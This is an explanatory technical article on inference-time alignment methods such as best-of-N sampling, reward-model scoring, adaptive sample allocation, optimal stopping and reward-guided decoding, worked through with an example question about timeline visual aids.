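# Sampling strategies for generating preference-aligned responses from language models at inference time

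## What is being sampled, scored and compared?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually fit a model to people's preferences by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Sampling strategies at inference time (when someone is using the model) don't change the weights. They draw several responses to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, gives each one a numerical score. The scores determine which response the user gets, or which one the language model tries to improve next. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives the usual reasons for this approach, which are that further training is expensive and can alter a model in unintended ways that are hard to detect. The drawback is that drawing several responses takes more computation for every request.

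The example here is a request from *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024). A user asks which kind of visual aid best depicts a timeline, and also asks for concise, accurate answers with reliable references. Ye and Ng proposed a method of drafting and revising responses to such requests, and tested it on open models from 2023 and 2024, many of them small.

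### How a response comes about

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the response. These steps repeat until the procedure picks a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds one token and each finished response is a path from the root. The number of paths grows exponentially with length, so no procedure can evaluate them all.

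Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same response to the same prompt every time. Sampling picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Two sampled runs on the same prompt can produce very different responses, because every later probability depends on the early picks. For example, if the answer to the timeline question opens with "Gantt", it is likely to continue with several sentences about Gantt charts, rather than the answer that would have followed "A simple timeline".

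Temperature, written T, controls how much chance enters. The model first computes a raw score u for each token, and the decoding procedure turns these into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The leading token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many responses drawn at a temperature near zero will be almost identical, so ranking them with a reward model is of little use. A high temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, and these can make the text incoherent. Two common safeguards are to sample only from the k most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold (top-p). Lambert (2025), in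 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 as common settings when developers sample many responses per prompt for training.

### Where the score comes from

A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. The model processes the prompt and response as one sequence, and this layer converts its internal representation at the last position into a single number. Xiao and Zhu note that this number rates the complete response, not the intermediate steps.

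Its training data consist of comparisons. Someone reads two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. That someone may be another model: UltraRM-13B, the reward model behind many of Ye and Ng's results, learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the scores r to the recorded choices:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

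The sigmoid function converts the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives one half. Suppose two answers to the timeline question score 0.8 and 0.1. The gap is 0.7, so the formula gives a probability of about 67% that a labeller would choose the higher-scoring answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's choice. That penalty is 0.40 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.10 if not, so disagreements change the scores more. After training, the model scores responses one at a time, although it learned only from pairs.

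Adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction at 67%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A score of 0.8 therefore means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that a system that needs this probability, for instance to decide whether a response is safe to release, needs a separate calibration step.

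Training comparisons normally pair two responses to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so training does not settle whether 0.8 on the timeline question is better or worse than 0.5 on a question about tax. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to limit comparisons to one prompt, and argues that comparing across prompts can make the labels more accurate because such pairs tend to differ more in quality. Such comparisons would also make scores for different prompts comparable.

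Picking the best of several responses to one prompt needs none of this, since it uses only their order. Average scores over many prompts can also be used to compare two methods if both answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores them, because the constants then cancel in the difference. Scores from different reward models have no common unit. In Ye and Ng's charts, average UltraRM scores run from about 3 to 6 for one language model, while average ArmoRM scores stay between 0.17 and 0.18 for another. A gain of 0.005 would be too small to see on the UltraRM chart but would span at least half the range of the ArmoRM scores.

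### A scorer that does not receive the preference

A single number has to absorb everything that matters about an answer. For the timeline question that means at least brevity, accuracy and sourcing, and the labellers' choices fix the exchange rate between them. The user may want a different one. Some notation makes the difficulty easier to state:

- x is the prompt, here the question about timelines.
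- z is the preference statement, here the wish for concise answers with references.
- y is a complete response.
- π(y|x,z) is the probability that the reference model, the language model with its weights unchanged, produces y when its prompt contains x and z. Without a preference statement this becomes π(y|x).
- R(x,y) is a reward computed from the prompt and the response alone. R(x,z,y) is a reward that also takes the preference statement as input.
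- N is the sampling budget, the number of complete responses a method may generate for one prompt.

Ye and Ng define the reward as R(x,z,y), where z is the preference statement, but allow the shorter R(x,y) when the reward model already gives higher scores to responses that match z. They use the shorter form in their main comparison of rewards, where z is a request for informative, precise, creative, detailed, relevant and in-depth responses. They leave z out because UltraRM already gives higher scores to comprehensive answers, which is a reasonable justification for this z.

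A scorer that never receives z could serve the timeline user badly. Suppose the model generates 16 answers with z in its prompt, and most of them are short. If the scorer rewards detail, it may give its highest score to the longest answer, which covers five chart types and cites no sources. Selection then counteracts the prompt's preference for brevity, even as the average reward rises. This problem is separate from reward over-optimization, in which selection pushes a score past the point where it still tracks quality, because here the score had the wrong target from the start.

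The two can also match by construction. In a second experiment, Ye and Ng asked for news summaries of at most three sentences that focused on three keywords. They had no reward model for summaries, so they scored each one by its word overlap with an existing summary of the same article. The scorer did not receive the keywords, but GPT-3.5 had extracted them from that existing summary, so following z was a direct way to raise the score. A large gain from stating the preference is much less surprising here than it would be for the timeline question.

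The obvious remedy is to append the preference z to the reward model's prompt. The scores can then depend on z, but they may not. If the training comparisons never varied the preference, the model had little opportunity to learn that an answer can suit one reader and not another. A simple test is to score the same short and long answers twice, first with a stated preference for brevity and then with one for thoroughness. If the ranking does not change, R(x,z,y) is effectively R(x,y).

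The problem may show up in Ye and Ng's results. They trained one model on responses produced by their drafting-and-revising method and selected by UltraRM, and another on responses sampled without any preference statement. GPT-4 then judged both models' responses to new preference statements. The first model won at least 60% of comparisons on humour, professional tone, clarity and thoroughness. On conciseness it won only 43%, and its answers averaged 199 tokens, compared with 176 for the second model. A scorer that favours detail would produce this pattern, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't establish that the scorer caused it.

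### Four ways to answer the timeline question

The simplest strategy is to sample one response from π(y|x) and return it, without using a reward model or the user's preferences.

Repeated random sampling draws N responses independently from π(y|x), and best-of-N returns the one with the highest reward. If the scorer receives z, the wish for references affects only this selection, so a short, referenced answer can be returned only if the model happened to produce one.

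Prompted random sampling adds z to the prompt as one more sentence and draws N responses from π(y|x,z). The added sentence changes the probabilities of all N responses, so short answers with references should turn up more often, even before any selection.

The last strategy spends part of the budget on drafts and the rest on revisions. With N = 32, the model might generate 16 drafts from π(y|x,z). The reward model scores them, and the language model writes a critique of the highest-scoring draft. It then generates 16 revisions with the question, the preference, that draft and the critique in its prompt. The final answer is the highest-scoring of all 32 responses, so it can be a draft. In Ye and Ng's illustration, the draft listed types of chart and cited nothing, even though the prompt included a request for references. The critique called for smaller sections and a source for each claim,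 and the revised answer closed with a reference list that began with Wikipedia's article on timelines. The list satisfies the request in form, but a person would still have to check whether the article supports the answer.

Drafting and revising differs from plain repeated random sampling both in revising responses and in including the preference in the prompt. Comparing it with random sampling that also has the preference in its prompt isolates the effect of revision. Ye and Ng treat that baseline as a special case of their method in which all N responses are drafts. On two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, they dropped both the preference statement and the critique, so those results bear only on revision.

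Methods with the same N can also require different amounts of computation. N counts only complete responses, so it leaves out the critique and the longer prompt that each revision requires. Raman and colleagues instead count queries to the language model, so the critique would count as one query. Waiting time differs too, because a computer with enough capacity can generate 32 independent responses in parallel, whereas revisions cannot start until the drafts have their scores. For this reason, Raman and colleagues limit their adaptive method to two rounds of sampling.

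### What the sampling is for

The selected response can go to a user or become training data. Lambert calls the first use best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged, and the second rejection sampling, which trains the model on the selected responses. Successful uses of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. In Ye and Ng's training runs for general instructions, the model generated 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and learned from the best, then repeated this twice with new prompts, for a total of 480,000 responses. A developer does this sampling once, but a service that uses best-of-N with 16 samples must generate 16 responses to every question, which partly explains why companies keep such settings for demanding tasks or paying customers.

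According to Lambert, chat products often use techniques related to best-of-N in their "Pro" tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel computation at inference time. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes a model that generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. This is more like revising drafts than drawing independent samples. Google also trained the model to use these longer reasoning paths, so the weights did not stay fixed. Google offered the mode to Ultra subscribers and brought it to Gemini 3 in December 2025.

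Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives the most explicit account. Its researchers sampled many independent lines of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and selected among them without knowing the right answer. It describes selecting by majority vote, with a second model that checks the work, or with a learned scoring function. With compute equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model, Claude reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the scoring model continued to improve results after majority voting had levelled off. Anthropic did not offer this method in the version of the model it released at the time. Anthropic could count how often the selection was right because GPQA has an answer key. The timeline question has none, and a majority vote is little help when no two answers are worded alike.

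## What does drawing more independent responses achieve?

For the timeline question, best-of-N draws N independent responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. The procedure is simple, so a few lines of probability are enough to work out most of what it can achieve.

### How often the selected response wins

Suppose someone compares the best of 16 answers with one new answer from the same model. All 17 answers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The selected answer therefore beats the new one 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time. For the best of N answers, the win rate is N/(N+1).

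The win rate of N/(N+1) assumes that no two answers have the same score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that if a tie counts as half a win, ties can only lower the win rate, so N/(N+1) is an upper bound.

In this calculation, the same reward model selects the answers and judges them. A scorer that assigned a random number to every answer would also produce a win rate of 94%, so the figure is not evidence that the answers have improved. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that accuracy on school mathematics problems can even fall as the score rises.

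The same counting argument works for larger budgets. The best of 64 answers beats the best of a separate 32 with probability 64/96, or two thirds. Doubling the budget gives this two-thirds chance of a higher score whatever the starting N, but that probability doesn't determine how much higher the score will be.

### How far selection moves the output

From the user's side, best-of-N looks like a different language model, one that gives high-scoring responses more often. Beirami and colleagues worked out its exact probabilities. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y if all N draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself, which happens with probability

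F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

If the model writes the highest-scoring answer 1% of the time, setting N = 16 raises the probability of returning it to 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. An equally common answer from the middle of the ranking is almost never returned. The formula implies that no response can become more than N times as likely as before.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes these changes in one number. It is the average, over the responses that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Researchers usually want a high reward at a low divergence, because a model that stays close to the original probably keeps abilities that the reward model doesn't measure.

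The divergence is easy to derive when scores never tie. Replace each score with its rank u, the share of fresh draws that would score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All N draws have ranks below u with probability uᴺ, so the winner's rank has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N−1) log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/N, which gives

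KL divergence = log N − (N−1)/N

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates it with a system that keeps drawing until a response falls within a chosen set. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the set's probability. For N = 32, the formula gives 2.5 nats, the same divergence as accepting only the top 8% of responses.

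Divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so large divergences require very many samples. Reaching 10 nats, a level that OpenAI typically reached with reinforcement learning, would take about 60,000. But far fewer samples can still improve responses substantially. In OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI notes that this may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

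Several earlier papers treated the formula as exact for all language models. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound and can be far above the true divergence. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher. However many samples the system draws, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at N = 64 and keeps growing with N. The win rate cannot exceed 75%, because half of all comparisons are between two copies of the better output.

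The formula is loose when the samples contain many duplicates and accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose once N reached about 20. Paragraph-long answers to the timeline question would rarely repeat word for word, so the formula should be close for them. When the formula is loose, charts that plot reward against it make best-of-N look worse than it is.

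### Why each doubling adds less

We need the distribution of rewards to work out how much higher the best score is, because win rates and divergences do not show this. Suppose the rewards for one prompt follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| N | Chance of beating one fresh draw | KL divergence, upper bound (nats) | Expected best reward |
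|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 97% | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

Going from 8 to 16 samples adds 0.34 to the expected best reward, while going from 32 to 64 adds 0.27 and takes four times as many additional samples. If these rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.27 means a labeller would choose the higher-scoring answer only about 57% of the time.

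Raman and colleagues proved that, for any distribution, each extra sample adds no more on average than the one before it. A new response helps only by the amount it exceeds the current best. Since the current best never falls, the expected excess cannot grow.

The gain from doubling the number of responses depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. If rewards followed an exponential distribution, where very high scores are more common than on a bell curve, each doubling would raise the expected highest reward by a roughly constant amount, about 0.69 times the average reward. If most responses score near the maximum, extra samples soon add almost nothing. Two prompts can therefore need very different numbers of responses, even with the same language model and reward model.

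### Answers the model almost never writes

Selection can only return a response that the model has drawn. If a fraction p of the model's responses are of the desired kind, the chance of getting at least one in N independent draws is 1 − (1−p)ᴺ. Suppose the model adds reliable references to one timeline answer in 1,000. With 64 samples, the chance of seeing at least one such answer is about 6%. Reaching a 50% chance takes 693 samples, and reaching 95% takes almost 3,000. A perfect reward model would not change these numbers, but a different prompt might, by changing p.

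Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, compare the reference model with an imagined better model. If the better model often writes responses that the reference model would be much less likely to write, N must be very large to match the better model.

Sriraman and Block also proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best win rate possible from independent samples, provided that the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical responses correctly. Earlier theoretical work had found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured the average true reward, which is hard to define when the only data are comparisons. If Sriraman and Block's conditions hold, a cleverer way of choosing among the same samples would improve the win rate little, so improvement has to come from better samples or a better reward model. If N is too large,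 best-of-N can still do harm by favouring responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Drawing more responses has a limit, which shows up in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, scored near zero on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, at every setting of a method that varied the number of samples per question.

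### Dividing a budget among prompts

Prompts differ in how much they gain from more samples, so a system that answers several at once can do better by giving them different numbers of samples. Suppose it has 32 samples to divide between two prompts, and rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0 for the first prompt and 0.2 for the second.

Splitting the 32 samples evenly gives an expected best response 1.77 above average for the first prompt and 0.35 above for the second, a total of 2.12. Giving 28 samples to the first and 4 to the second raises the total to 2.22. The best split is about 25 to 7, which gives 2.24, and an even split would need 40 samples to match it. But a split of 31 to 1 gives only 2.06, less than the even split, because the first few samples for any prompt raise its expected best the most.

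The split depends only on gains in score, so it doesn't matter that scores for different prompts have no common starting point. The spread of the scores still affects it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.2 means a labeller would choose the better answer 55% of the time, so the uneven split moves samples to the prompt whose answers differ more noticeably.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the spreads in advance. Raman and colleagues' method AdaBoN, first released in 2025, estimates them with part of the budget:

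1. The language model draws the same number of responses for every prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. AdaBoN estimates each prompt's reward distribution by replacing every observed reward with a small bell curve and adding the curves together.
3. It simulates further draws from these estimates to predict how much the best reward would rise with one more sample, two more, and so on. This step doesn't use the language model.
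4. It assigns the remaining samples one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest predicted gain. The language model then generates them all in a second round.

Giving each sample to the prompt with the largest predicted next gain is the best possible policy when the predictions are exact, because a prompt's gain never increases from one sample to the next. When the predictions are only estimates, the policy is a good rule of thumb. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second, whereas generating the responses takes minutes.

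An example from Raman and colleagues shows why it helps to draw a first round of samples before allocating the rest. Each answer is either acceptable (reward 1) or not (reward 0). One prompt gets an acceptable answer 95% of the time and the other 5%. With 25 samples each, the expected total of the two prompts' best rewards is 1.72 out of 2. Drawing 10 for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt still lacks an acceptable answer raises it to 1.87. With 50 samples each, the even split already reaches 1.92, so a cleverer method could add at most about 0.08.

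### How well AdaBoN works

Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN on all 12 pairings of four language models with three reward models. The language models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The main experiments used 50 batches of five prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, with a budget of 120 samples per prompt, or 600 per batch. AdaBoN used 450 of those samples in the first round, so it could distribute only the remaining 150 unevenly.

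The main measure is the batch win rate, the probability that AdaBoN's five best rewards add up to more than those of an even split with the same budget. The median win rate ranged from 54% to 62% across the 12 pairs, where 50% would mean no advantage. AdaBoN beat the even split in 76% to 100% of batches, depending on the pair. Its advantage grew with the number of prompts per batch, and with 20 prompts it beat the even split in every batch for the Mistral language model.

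The effect is much smaller for a single prompt. AdaBoN matched or beat the even split on about 51% or 52% of individual prompts. It loses a little on some prompts and gains more on others, so it helps the average over many requests more than it helps a user with one question.

Raman and colleagues also estimate that AdaBoN can compete with even splits that have 20% more samples. They add up the chances that AdaBoN does at least as well as each even split, from 1 to 240 samples per prompt. The median total is around 150, against an actual budget of 120. The gap between them overstates the saving. For a single prompt, plain best-of-120 would itself score about 130, because it sometimes beats larger budgets by luck.

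AdaBoN does worst with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the ArmoRM reward model. With this pair, most responses score near the top and a minority score much lower, so extra samples add little for any prompt. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts, AdaBoN's median batch win rate with this pair was 49%, and it beat the even split in only 38% of batches.

A simpler rule, which allocated the remaining samples in proportion to each prompt's standard deviation, did no better than an even split. After 90 draws, a prompt with a wide spread may already have an excellent answer, and the benefit of another draw depends on how likely it is to beat that answer. This is consistent with the example with spreads of 1.0 and 0.2, where no samples had been drawn yet.

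Raman and colleagues did not compare AdaBoN with an earlier method, from Damani and colleagues in 2024, that trains a separate model to predict the gain from extra samples. This was partly because the comparison would have required training 216,000 small networks in their experiments. Every AdaBoN result also uses the scores of the reward model that selects the answers, so the experiments measure how efficiently AdaBoN raises that score, not whether people would prefer the answers.

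### When to stop sampling for one prompt

AdaBoN cannot shift samples between prompts when only one prompt arrives. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that it would then always use the full budget, generating as many responses as best-of-N and taking twice as long. A system with one prompt can save samples only by stopping early.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats the decision of when to stop drawing responses as a version of Pandora's box, a problem from economics in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best one. If the reward distribution is known, the best policy is to keep drawing until a response's reward reaches a fixed threshold. The threshold is the reward at which the expected improvement from one more draw equals the cost of that draw.

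Suppose a system uses a threshold rule, drawing responses until one ranks in the top fraction w. It needs 1/w draws on average, and the accepted response has an average rank of 1 − w/2, where 1 is the best. Best-of-40 reaches an average rank of 40/41. The threshold rule reaches the same average rank with 20.5 draws on average, just over half as many.

The threshold rule is slow because it draws responses one after another, and its output moves further from the reference model than that of best-of-40. Its divergence is log 20.5, or 3.0 nats, by the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, compared with at most 2.7 nats for best-of-40.

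In practice, the system must also learn the distribution of rewards as it samples. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the upper tail from the rewards seen so far, and set the threshold high while the estimate is uncertain to avoid stopping too soon. Across four language models and two reward models, their method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-N to reach the same quality. They measured quality as the estimated chance that a user would accept the response, relative to a response at the 99th percentile of rewards for that prompt.

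Jacobson and colleagues limit the delay by allowing at most two batches. If the best response of the first batch has rank u, a second batch of N responses raises the expected rank by

N/(N+1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N+1)

If the best response in the first batch has a rank of 0.90, another 16 responses would add about 0.05 to that rank. If its rank is 0.99, they would add less than 0.001, so the system should stop. Using ranks makes the rule work for any reward model, but it discards how much the rewards differ. The rule therefore treats a prompt whose answers all have nearly equal rewards the same as one whose rewards vary greatly, whereas AdaBoN would give the first prompt fewer samples.

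In simulations, the two-batch rule needed 25% fewer responses to match best-of-40 when it had the true ranks, but only 10% fewer when it had to estimate them from the first batch. When waiting time also counted, the saving was close to zero if a batch's size didn't affect how long it took, and reached 28% if time grew in proportion to size and delays were weighted heavily.

Jacobson and colleagues also describe two methods from 2026, BEACON and LAND, which stop sampling when the expected gain from continuing falls below a set threshold. BEACON assumes a normal distribution and updates it as rewards arrive, while LAND fits a mixture of distributions to other prompts in advance. Other methods save computation by abandoning weak responses before they are finished.

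### Stopping at an acceptable response

All these rules compare a response only with others from the same model. If none of the 32 answers to the timeline question includes a usable reference, best-of-32 still returns one of them, and an answer may still meet a threshold based on ranks. Ordinary comparison data cannot prevent this because it records which of two answers a labeller preferred, not whether both were bad.

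Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the data by letting labellers reject both answers. They fix the reward for rejection at zero, so each score can be interpreted on its own. A positive score means that a labeller is more likely to accept the response than reject it, and a score of 0.7 means that the chance of acceptance is about 67%.

One method splits the budget into small batches, for example two of 16 instead of one of 32, and stops after any batch if the best response so far passes a threshold. Its fast setting uses a threshold of zero. Its cautious setting raises the threshold from 0.60 after 16 responses to 0.75 after 32, and can decline to answer if no response passes.

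The threshold has to rise because the reward model makes errors. Among 32 bad answers, there is a good chance that at least one scores too high, and selection will pick that one. Rho and Lee therefore set each threshold so that, on prompts where acceptable answers are rare, the best of N responses passes no more often than a single response would pass a threshold of zero.

The test used a much easier problem than the timeline question. A model with only 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if its sentiment was positive. A sentiment classifier provided the true scores, and random noise was added to them to simulate human labellers. With ordinary best-of-N, the average true score rose between N = 1 and N = 32, but the reward model also passed more unacceptable responses, up from 104 to 210.

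The cautious setting cut this number by 70% to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But it failed to recognise 548 acceptable responses, compared with 74 for ordinary best-of-32. The fast setting cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds and accepted 225 unacceptable responses, slightly more than best-of-32. Both settings sampled in the same two batches, so the improvement in reliability came from the stricter threshold, not from sampling in stages. A developer could apply that threshold to ordinary best-of-32 too, if the reward model were trained on judgements from labellers who could reject both answers.

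## How can a reward model steer a response before it is finished?

Best-of-N scores answers only when they are complete. If an answer to the timeline question goes wrong in its first sentence, the language model still writes the rest of it. Scoring complete answers also doesn't make the model more likely to write a kind of answer that it rarely writes. Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model earlier, to choose the next token, abandon a weak draft or replace a passage.

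### Choosing each token by its score

The most direct method comes from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*. At each step, the language model supplies its k most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each of these tokens appended, and ARGS combines the two numbers:

score(token) = log π(token | text so far) + λ · r(text so far + token)

The procedure adds the highest-scoring token to the response and repeats. The weight λ sets the strength of the guidance, and λ = 0 gives ordinary greedy decoding.

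Suppose token A has a log probability of −0.5 and a reward of 0.2, while token B has a log probability of −1.2 and a reward of 1.0. With λ = 1, A scores −0.3 and B scores −0.2, so ARGS picks B. With λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.4 and −0.7, so it picks A. The choice flips at λ = 0.875. Reward models use different scales, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so developers have to tune λ again for each reward model.

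Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Their reward model, trained on the same dataset, matched the human choice in 75% of held-out comparisons. With k = 10 and λ = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. That percentage has no fixed meaning, because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. The same reward model also both guided and scored the responses. The GPT-4 evaluation is more informative. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons, a figure that includes ties.

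ARGS generates only one response, so its sampling budget is N = 1, but this leaves out most of the computation. With 10 candidates per token, a 128-token response requires 1,280 reward scores, whereas best-of-64 requires 64. Computation or running time is therefore a fairer measure than N. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ran ARGS on the 2025 model Qwen3-8B. Going from 10 to 20 candidates per token increased the time per response from 30 to 55 seconds without increasing the reward.

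Strong guidance can also make responses worse. In Khanov and colleagues' experiments, the average reward rose with λ up to a point and then fell, and the responses became less relevant to the prompt. When Wang and colleagues raised the strength from 0.5 to 2 on Qwen3-8B, the reward kept rising even though the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as unguided ones fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this drop but lowered the average reward.

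### What score should half an answer get?

ARGS scores fragments with a reward model trained on complete responses. Bradley–Terry training constrains only the score at the end of each complete response, not the score after a fragment such as "A Gantt chart is". *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scores of fragments can therefore be arbitrary. For example, a good answer to the timeline question might list its references at the end. A reward model that gives higher scores to responses with references could steer the text away from this answer, because most of its fragments would have none.

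Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, blame this mismatch for the weak results of ARGS in their tests. Across 12 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, ARGS always had a lower average reward than best-of-1,024, often by more than 5 points. The comparison favors best-of-1,024, which generated 1,024 responses while ARGS generated one.

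Even an ideal scorer needs a definition of the value of an unfinished response. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, the reference model completes opening P with one of two equally likely endings, which give rewards of 6 and −6. It always completes opening Q with a reward of 4.

The average final reward is 0 for P and 4 for Q, while the highest reachable reward is 6 for P and 4 for Q. Q is the better choice if the reference model writes the rest without guidance, but P is better if guidance continues and can distinguish P's two endings. The highest reachable reward can also mislead, because it may belong to an ending that the reference model would almost never write or that the reward model scores too highly.

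A third definition lies between the average and the maximum:

V(fragment) = β · log(average of exp(final reward / β))

The average is over the reference model's continuations, and a smaller β gives the good endings more weight. Opening P has a value of 5.3 at β = 1, which is higher than Q's, but only 1.7 at β = 10, which is lower than Q's. Choosing tokens in proportion to π · exp(V/β) would produce complete responses with exactly the probabilities that QAlign, a method described below, aims for. However, V is hard to compute because it depends on every possible continuation.

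### Training a scorer for unfinished text

Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the average. The reference model generates many complete responses, and an ordinary reward model scores them. A second model, called a value function, learns to predict the final score from each unfinished version of a response. During decoding, its prediction replaces r in the ARGS formula.

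Another approach is to train a reward model directly on partial responses. PARGS, a 2024 method by Rashid and others, cuts both responses in each comparison to the same length and assumes that the preferred response also had the better opening. Suppose the best answer to the timeline question and two poor ones all open with "Gantt", and a middling answer opens differently. The middling answer loses to the best one but beats the two poor ones, so the "Gantt" opening wins only one comparison in three. The trained model therefore gives that opening the lower score, even though it leads to the best answer.

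Rashid and colleagues' method, FaRMA, trains a reward model to score each fragment by the highest reward reachable from it. The model learns from ordinary comparisons of complete responses, and is also trained to match each fragment's score to the highest score among its one-token extensions. A single call to the model returns scores for every possible next token, which removes the main source of extra computation in ARGS. On a summarization dataset, FaRMA took an average of 3.0 seconds to generate a response, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier token-level methods.

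Some language models already provide a signal for choosing individual tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tokens that suit the preferences tend to become more probable. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) chooses the token whose probability DPO increased by the largest factor, among those that are plausible under the trained model. Running the models from before and after DPO side by side takes about as much computation as best-of-2. The method achieved a higher average reward than best-of-2 in all 24 combinations of four Llama and Qwen models with six datasets. However, best-of-2 is a weak baseline, and the method requires both the DPO-trained model and the version from before DPO.

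Wang and colleagues' experiments show that a trained value function can be fragile. They ran controlled decoding and ARGS on two language models, each paired with a Skywork reward model, and compared the average reward over 1,000 test prompts with that of unguided responses. Both methods generated one response per prompt, with 10 candidates for each token. On Qwen3-8B, controlled decoding raised the average reward on HH-RLHF from 2.76 to 3.09, and ARGS raised it to 3.23.

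Plain controlled decoding did not help on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). With the Skywork reward model, the average reward fell even under weak guidance. With UltraRM, the best setting gained 0.06, which Wang and colleagues consider indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data made no difference, nor did changing the learning rate or network design. Yet ARGS raised the reward on the same model from −0.24 to 1.87.

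Wang and colleagues suggest that the value function did not generalize from its training responses to the test prompts. ARGS avoids this problem because it has no value function. In their version of ARGS, the reward model also scores each fragment as if the response ended there, which at least gives it a text with an ending. The result is evidence against this implementation of controlled decoding, whose value function used the language model's last internal layer, but not against every way of predicting final rewards. It does mean developers cannot assume that a value function that works for one language model will work for another.

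### Dropping weak responses early

Speculative rejection starts many responses in parallel, scores them while they are incomplete and stops generating those with the lowest scores. These scores may be reliable enough to identify weak responses even when they are too unreliable for choosing individual tokens.

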